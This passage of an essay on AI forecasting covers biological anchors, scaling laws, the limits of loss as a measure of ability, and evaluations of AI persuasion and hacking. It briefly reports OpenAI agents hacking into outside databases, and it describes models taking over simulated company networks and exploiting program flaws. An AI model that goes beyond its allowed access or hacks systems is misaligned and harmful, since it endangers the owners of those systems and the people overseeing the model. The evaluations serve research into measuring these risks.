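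By 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could do up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, so Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly on schedule. But to match a person's abilities, the chip would also need the right program, and with neural networks, finding that program through training takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

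### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), tried to estimate the training compute as well. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide to how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods.

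| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ operations would be too few.

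In all three neural-network anchors, the model is assumed to perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, and to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The anchors differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word can be corrected at once, but it might take a year before anyone could correct a model learning to run a company. Cotra's figures imply very roughly 3 × 10¹³ practice tasks. Training therefore takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹, operations if each task lasts 32 seconds, and about 10³⁴ if each lasts nine hours.

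The genome anchor is based on the size of human DNA, which holds only about 750 million bytes. Evolution produced that DNA through selection over whole lifetimes. Researchers could perhaps search in a similar way for a small set of instructions that produces a large, capable network. Cotra doubts they could do this soon, because it would require something like an understanding of how genes build a brain.

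For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor had about as much computing power as a tiny worm. About 10²¹ such animals, each doing 10⁴ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, would do 10⁴¹ operations in total. She thinks people could probably produce intelligence with less computation, since natural selection wasn't aimed at producing it efficiently.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

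### Passing the lifetime mark

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the lifetime anchor as the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. That is about a billion seconds, so with Carlsmith's central estimate the sum is

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The group's published estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). GPT-4 therefore used about 20 times as much computation as a human upbringing, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. These ratios are very uncertain because they depend on how many operations per second the brain performs. If it performs only 10¹³, GPT-3 had already used about 30 times as much computation as an upbringing in 2020. If it performs 10¹⁷, Grok 4 used more than an upbringing but GPT-4 used less.

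GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject, pass professional exams and write short programs, but it could not be trusted to run a long project. Later models can work alone for much longer. None has yet brought the change Cotra describes, in which the world economy's growth rises from about 3% to about 30% a year. Nor has any model learned to talk and reason from as little experience as a child gets. Abilities kept arriving unevenly, with no sudden jump at 10²⁴. Moravec had expected this unevenness when he compared advancing computers to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess, and only much later social interaction and the control of a body.

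This doesn't refute Cotra, because she never expected 10²⁴ operations to be enough. She first set the median for this anchor 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷, because GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. She then raised the median to 10²⁸, reasoning that if a little more computation than the largest training run of 2019 had been enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it. That run used about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million.

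Her estimates assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to adjust for improvements since then. If each operation became three times as useful every year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations using 2020 methods. This exceeds her median for the lifetime anchor but is a hundredth of her median for the brain-sized network needing the least computation. The lifetime anchor has become somewhat less plausible, though she allowed that it might need much more computation than the median.

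### Fewer connections, more knowledge

Cotra's brain-sized network would have about 100 times as many parameters as Kimi K3. This might reassure anyone who expects danger only from models as large as brains.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in interviews in 2023 that the largest chatbots may have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections than people do. The chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet they knew far more than any one person.

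The comparison is good evidence that a model doesn't need as many connections as a brain to know more facts. It's weaker evidence that models are better at learning, because GPT-3 had over 50,000 times as much experience per connection as a person. Cotra counts GPT-3's training text as about 10¹¹ seconds of reading, or over half a second per parameter. A person has at least 10¹⁴ synapses and has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, or at most a hundred-thousandth of a second per synapse. People also use their synapses for seeing, walking and recognising their friends, which a test of general knowledge doesn't measure.

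Hinton also worries because identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it. Moravec described a simpler version in 1998, in which a company trains one robot and copies the result to all the others, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. A forecast that compares one brain with one model doesn't account for learning shared between copies.

Comparing processing speed instead of connections also gives a poor indication of capability. At roughly human reading speed, about three tokens a second, DeepSeek R1 performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Cotra's figures imply about 10¹² for a mouse brain, so R1 has about a fifth of a mouse's processing power by this measure, yet it can write working software. In 2020 Cotra wrote that her framework implied the models of the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees,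 which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. That would be a strange description of R1, which is better than a mouse at mathematics but worse at evading predators.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects the whole method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations, including one with Moravec set in 1988. In a book published in 1988, Moravec estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected machines to match human intelligence around 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by then, but they did not match human intelligence.

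Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they can hardly measure the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how knowledge reduces the computing power required. So they can't work out a date from a graph of computing power, even a good one.

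He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't say when the world would end, because we don't know today's minimum. We would only know that the problem was getting worse. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that computing power is growing, but doesn't know how much is dangerous, can't say when the danger will arrive.

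He is also confident that a machine could match a person with less computation than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do very many things at once. A computer can do a billion steps one after another, and it can imitate parallel work by taking the steps in turn. A brain can't speed up a long sequence of steps by adding neurons. This fits Carlsmith's point about bricks, and it means the brain's total computation isn't the minimum a machine would need.

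Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism is aimed at a claim Cotra didn't make. She allowed for new kinds of AI, and argued that once people can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive, known route, somebody will probably build it by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes the same argument for treating her dates as roughly the latest that transformative AI would arrive. Cotra was less sure of this. She thought several distortions might cancel out, and treated her result as a rough central estimate.

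Yudkowsky replies that a route which doesn't work can't set a latest date, however much computing power people buy. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky, since developers have kept making large neural networks more capable, although they have changed the training as well as the size. But his defence also makes the forecast less useful for judging danger, because a latest date for transformative AI can't rule out an earlier disaster. The OpenAI agents that hacked into outside databases did so before AI had transformed the economy.

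Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about Moravec's 1988 forecast, which pointed to human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky treats it as a plain failure. Karnofsky thinks it looks impressive beside the common assumption that nothing of the kind was remotely near. Which of them is right depends on when human-level AI arrives.

### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander again discusses Cotra's model. He thinks most of her assumptions have held up well, including her estimates of spending and chip prices, but that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox of a later version of the model. That version projected that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the methods, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. The actual factor was about 10.7.

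Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra assumed it would improve by about 30% a year, but the real rate was about 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to Cotra's 3 × 10³⁴ for medium tasks requires a 10¹¹-fold increase. This takes about 20 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and about 11 years at 10.7 times a year, which moves the date from 2040 to 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2040, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

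The same calculation shows that the neuroscience has little effect on the forecast. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the required training changes in proportion, the date moves by only about three years at the faster rate. Alexander says that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with tasks that take hours to days barely changes the forecast. The result depended much more on how fast AI companies were improving their methods than on the questions about worms and genomes that people argued over a great deal.

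With the newer figures, Crox's version of the model gives 2030. Alexander is encouraged that correcting so few numbers produces a date that matches current expectations. But those expectations are also forecasts, which events have not yet confirmed. A forecaster with this many adjustable inputs could also have got the efficiency figure right in 2020 and then unintentionally adjusted another input until the answer looked reasonable again.

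### Forecasting without the brain

Current forecasters pay more attention to what AI systems do. One popular measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tests can measure.

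According to Alexander, the forecasters at AI Futures guess that AI could begin to improve itself in earnest when it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes a little over three doublings. That would take about 13 months if task length doubles every four months, or about 23 months if it doubles every seven. METR's tests are tidier than most real work, so a model that reaches 160 hours on them may not be able to do a month of a researcher's job.

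Forecasters also extrapolate AI companies' revenue, because customers mostly pay for work they find useful. Using revenue avoids the problem of artificial tests, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A chatbot that helps millions of people with their homework can earn more than a model that finds security holes, and a company may decide not to sell its most dangerous model.

Research speed-up, meaning how much faster AI research goes with AI's help, matters because it can change all the other trends. When Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. But the effect can be smaller than people expect. If programming takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% of its original time (60% for the other work and 4% for programming), so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. A much larger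 speed-up would require AI to shorten the rest of the work too, such as choosing what to test and waiting for experiments to finish.

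## How well size and compute predict dangerous AI abilities

Forecasters who start from the brain have to guess how much computing power an ability takes, but researchers can train language models of different sizes and measure the effect. As a result, researchers can predict a model's loss well, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. Hacking and persuasion are especially hard to predict from size because they depend heavily on what developers and users do after the main training run.

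### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, training data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough,

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / number of parameters)^0.076

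Under this power law, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a fall of about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

Because these exponents are so small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute. But the trends were very steady, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore estimate the loss of a model far larger than any it had built, which made it easier to justify the cost of building it. The trend has to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

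### Gopher and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that, to get the most from ten times as much compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years companies built much larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times as much compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each. They attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers lower this rate gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as training ends. Kaplan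 and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so their measurements from partway through a run made training on less data look worse than it was. This distorted their estimate of how fast the best model size grows with compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

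The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little data.

Researchers tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as an existing model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a collection of varied language tasks.

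| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from too few parameters (by the formula) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little data (by the formula) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss (by the formula) | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |
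| BIG-bench score | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Gopher had so many parameters that adding more would barely have helped, while its lack of data added five times as much loss as its limited parameter count. The comparison with Chinchilla is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm, and it covers only one pair of large models. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, but their version also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

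Ranking these two models by parameters gets the order backwards. Ranking them by training compute gives a near tie, which is also wrong but less misleading. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on most of the tests they shared, although training MT-NLG took about 1.5 times as much compute.

Since then, parameter counts have become even less informative. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Some developers have used a much higher ratio, which gives them a small model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This took more compute than training Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters. Parameter count is therefore the weakest of the usual measures. Training compute is better because it reflects both parameters and data, but it doesn't reflect how efficiently the compute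 was used.

### Why loss doesn't determine ability

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss wouldn't be enough to determine what the model can do. Suppose two models are completing a ten-token command. Model A gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, more than it gives to any other token. Model B gives 0.9 to nine of the correct tokens but only 0.01 to the tenth. B has the lower average loss per token, 0.56 compared with A's 0.69. But if each model always chooses its most probable token, only A gets the command right.

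Some harmful outputs hardly depend on loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted text samples from Chinchilla and found them about as toxic as Gopher's.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which small models failed at a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. On one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and the scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues call these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear like this, a developer could test a series of models, find nothing worrying, and then build a larger one that can do serious harm.

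Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the tests. A model's skill can grow smoothly while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. For example, if an answer has ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds about 0.1% of the time, which a test with 100 questions will probably record as zero. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%.

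Over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring, one of which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, most of the jump in performance at larger model sizes disappeared.

This explanation of many of the jumps is convincing, but harm can still arrive suddenly when the underlying skill grows smoothly, because harm often depends on completing every step. An intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to steal a database steals none of it. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often the right way to measure harm. Evaluators can get some warning by scoring each step separately, as long as they know what the steps are.

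A test's mix of questions also affects how sudden progress looks, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out. The average score rises gradually if each of 100 questions becomes solvable at a different amount of compute, but jumps if they all become solvable at about the same amount. A smooth curve on a varied test therefore doesn't show that each ability it measures improved smoothly.

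### What a given amount of compute can achieve

A developer or regulator usually wants to know how good a model could become after post-training, rather than how good the average model is. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this from about 5,000 existing results and over 2,000 models they tested themselves. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

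The researchers then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still worked for newer ones. It did on four of the six tests, including the science and general knowledge tests, where the share of newer models scoring below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On maths, the curve kept moving up as developers found better methods. Over the whole period, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the maths test, but only from 15% to 52% on the general knowledge test, where larger models kept a clear advantage.

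None of the six tests measures a dangerous ability, but the difference between maths and knowledge may still be a useful guide. Knowledge of which pathogens spread most easily may depend on scale in a fairly stable way. Finding a security hole is more like solving a maths problem, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked, and developers can train the model by rewarding successful attempts. If the analogy holds, a compute figure chosen today will go out of date faster for hacking than for biological knowledge.

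Zhang and colleagues also reduced the models' six scores to a few underlying factors. Only the main factor rose clearly with compute. So compute indicates reasonably well how capable a model is overall, but not whether it is unusually good at one thing.

Training compute ranks models less reliably before post-training. Models that had only learned to predict text quite often scored lower on a test than models trained with less compute. After post-training, the best attainable scores rose much more consistently with compute. Compute therefore seems to indicate a model's potential, which developers may or may not bring out.

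### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it also reflects improvements in data and training methods. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that log-perplexity is the best single guide to progress, and wants developers to agree on limits based partly on it.

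The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning well. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models began to show what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year.

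If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 40% to 47%. These differences multiply over a long piece of text. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the whole passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high (e^(0.15 × 100)). This makes it easier to see how a small change in the average could accompany a large change in what a model can write, though giving existing code a high probability is not the same as being able to solve new problems.

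Microsoft then published a result for its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test. The model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model (the model before post-training) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This shows that two companies can compare their models in this way, but the comparison depended on two unusual conditions. OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test, and both companies' models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

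Log-perplexity, a model's average loss per token, is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the first appears better because its loss is spread over more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes corrects for this, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to do so. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose another correction. After applying it, they found that Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

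The same problem could affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Code is also a narrow test, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3.

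A more serious problem is that log-perplexity misses much of what made recent models more capable. Letting a model reason at length before it answers can greatly improve the answer without changing the loss, as Pachocki acknowledges in his list of limitations, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) differ little on OpenAI's chart.

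GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are very different in practice. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. That 27-point gap is larger than the gap of about 16 points between GPT-4 and LLaMA-65B, a much weaker Meta model from the same year. Tracking only OpenAI's log-perplexity would have missed this nearly three years of progress, most of which came from post-training and inference compute.

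OpenAI's loss has since fallen quickly, and its models have become much better at mathematics. The two changes may well be connected, but Mowshowitz points out that post-training and everything else were improving at the same time, and the maths result is a single observation. To show that a loss of 0.76 caused the improvement, OpenAI would need to apply the same post-training to several base models with different losses and test them on the same problems.

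Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki doesn't claim otherwise. He expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A regulator couldn't tell from a forecast of 0.69 whether the next model will be able to design a pathogen.

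Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. As models approach it, further reductions will become smaller, but Pachocki thinks each reduction could bring a bigger gain in intelligence. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss, while going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove only about an eighth. Equal reductions in log-perplexity may therefore bring very different gains in ability. The measure is much more useful for showing that one company's base models are improving than for determining what they can do.

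### When less compute gives a better model

Ranking OpenAI's two main releases of 2025 by training compute puts them in the wrong order. GPT-5, released in August, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5, released in February. But GPT-5 used less compute for its main text-prediction training, according to an Epoch estimate reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

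OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, and the estimate leaves out compute used for post-training. But the estimate would have to be far off for GPT-5 to count as evidence that size predicts ability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. By one estimate in Transformer's article, such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found that post-training and longer reasoning were cheaper ways to improve a model.

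This doesn't mean that OpenAI would have gained nothing from a larger GPT-5. The effect of size is easiest to see among models that share the same methods. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes, and Epoch AI's scores put them in exactly the expected order:

| Parameters | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87 |
| 1.5 billion | 102 |
| 3 billion | 107 |
| 7 billion | 113 |
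| 14 billion | 116 |
| 32 billion | 119 |

The largest model has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 32 points more, or about 5 points for each doubling. Since late 2024, the best score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year. Very roughly, a year of progress has raised scores as much as making a model six times as large. Size therefore predicts scores much better within one family of models than between families. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model in the table scores slightly higher than Falcon-180B, which came out a year earlier.

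Reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, have driven much of the recent progress. Epoch finds that the best score among other models has risen by 6 points a year, less than half as fast as the best score among all models has risen since reasoning models appeared.

### Persuasion

A persuasive AI model is dangerous if someone uses it for fraud or political manipulation. In 2024 The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* cited a finding that large models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and treated it as one sign that AI progress had stalled. Progress hadn't stalled, but a later and much larger experiment supports the claim that increasing a model's size does little to make it more persuasive.

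In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale. Models trained with ten times as much compute moved opinions about 1.6 points further. Special post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the instructions in the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive.

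Two versions of GPT-4o released several months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the study would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI presumably changed the post-training, since the two versions shared a name and probably a base model.

The most effective prompts told the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Training a model to persuade people can make it more persuasive than a large increase in size would, but a regulator who looked only at training compute would not see the difference. Size still had some effect. The study measured short-term changes in opinion, which may be easier to produce than changes in how people vote or spend money.

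### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute's researchers gave seven models up to 10 million tokens for each attempt. On average, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

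The researchers then raised the limit to 100 million tokens. This improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' size or training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from scale. The experiment with more tokens is easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. It got further into the network when the researchers allowed it more inference compute, an improvement that no measure taken at the end of training can explain.

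The results also support scoring each step separately. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that gets past each one 90% of the time would complete them all in only about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step, it would succeed in about 27%. Someone who recorded only complete takeovers would have seen no successes until Mythos Preview, although the average number of steps completed had been rising for well over a year.

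The simulated network had no security staff trying to stop the attack, so these results don't measure how often the same model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Does general capability predict danger better than size?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of dozens of models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

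They compared this general score with the results of each safety test. One test measures knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a higher safety score if it knows less. Models with higher general scores tended to get lower safety scores on this test because they knew more about these subjects.

We would expect this, because a model that has learned a lot of biology will have learned some dangerous biology too. But the test uses multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right answer about a pathogen is much easier than producing the pathogen in a laboratory. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which would weaken the link without making the model much worse at other subjects.

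Ren and colleagues also calculated how well training compute predicted the results, and it sometimes did as well as general capability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the correlation was 0.79 with general capability and 0.80 with compute. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, both correlations were about 0.62. These results reasonably support using compute as a measure for these models. However, most of the models were released within a couple of years of one another, so differences in methods had less time to build up, and the researchers could estimate compute for only 21 of the 26 chat models.

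Overall, general capability is still a better predictor of dangerous knowledge and skills than compute. The choice between them matters mainly when they rank models differently, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In those cases, general capability reflects the better data, post-training and reasoning that compute leaves out. Outsiders can also test a model's capability when its size is secret.

General capability predicts dangerous abilities less well when a developer trains a model for one purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues made models much more persuasive without having to make them better at mathematics or science, and someone could make a model better at hacking in the same way. A direct test would reveal such an ability, provided testers gave the model as many tokens and as much help as a determined attacker would.

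## How dangerous abilities reach smaller models

In July 2025 Alibaba released a language model with 235 billion parameters. Seven months later it had one with 35 billion that was almost as capable. Epoch AI scores them at 145.8 and 144.9 on its index, a difference well within the margin of error. Other developers have made similar progress, so a size limit that covers the first model with a dangerous ability may miss a later, smaller model with the same ability.

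### Why the same ability needs less scale

Training a small model for longer can make it more capable. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, should have a loss of 1.95, almost as low as Chinchilla's 1.94. It has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters and needs no new method to reach that loss, although its training takes about 20% more compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

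To reduce training compute as well, developers need better algorithms or better data. They can remove repeated and useless text so that the model learns more from each operation, or use designs such as mixture-of-experts that need fewer operations per token.

Post-training can add abilities without adding parameters. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai credits every improvement to more post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic tested both models on hard tasks that involve exploiting a flaw in a program to take control of it. GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

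In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary text shows the student only one next word at each point, but the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. If the developer can't get these probabilities, the teacher can write out worked solutions for the student to imitate.

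In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly written by its larger model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, got 73% of the problems right on a competition maths test. The same base model got 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train R1, so it greatly understates how much was needed to produce the ability in the first place.

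Some people suspect that Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking, and a distilled model can't easily learn what the model it learns from refuses to do. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse than leading American models at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

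Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good home graphics card. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, so rounding makes most parameters slightly wrong. But each unit in the network adds up thousands of inputs, so the errors partly cancel out, and the model usually gets only a little worse. Quantization lets many more people run a model without changing its parameter count or training compute.

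Finally, spending more computing power on running a model can make up for some of its weakness. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts, and if a computer can check the answers, it can pick out a correct one. Some weaker models are also cheap enough to run many times. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at its simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

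An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of getting past a particular step, and repeated failures against a real company could set off alarms.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ operations will then take 10²⁵ after

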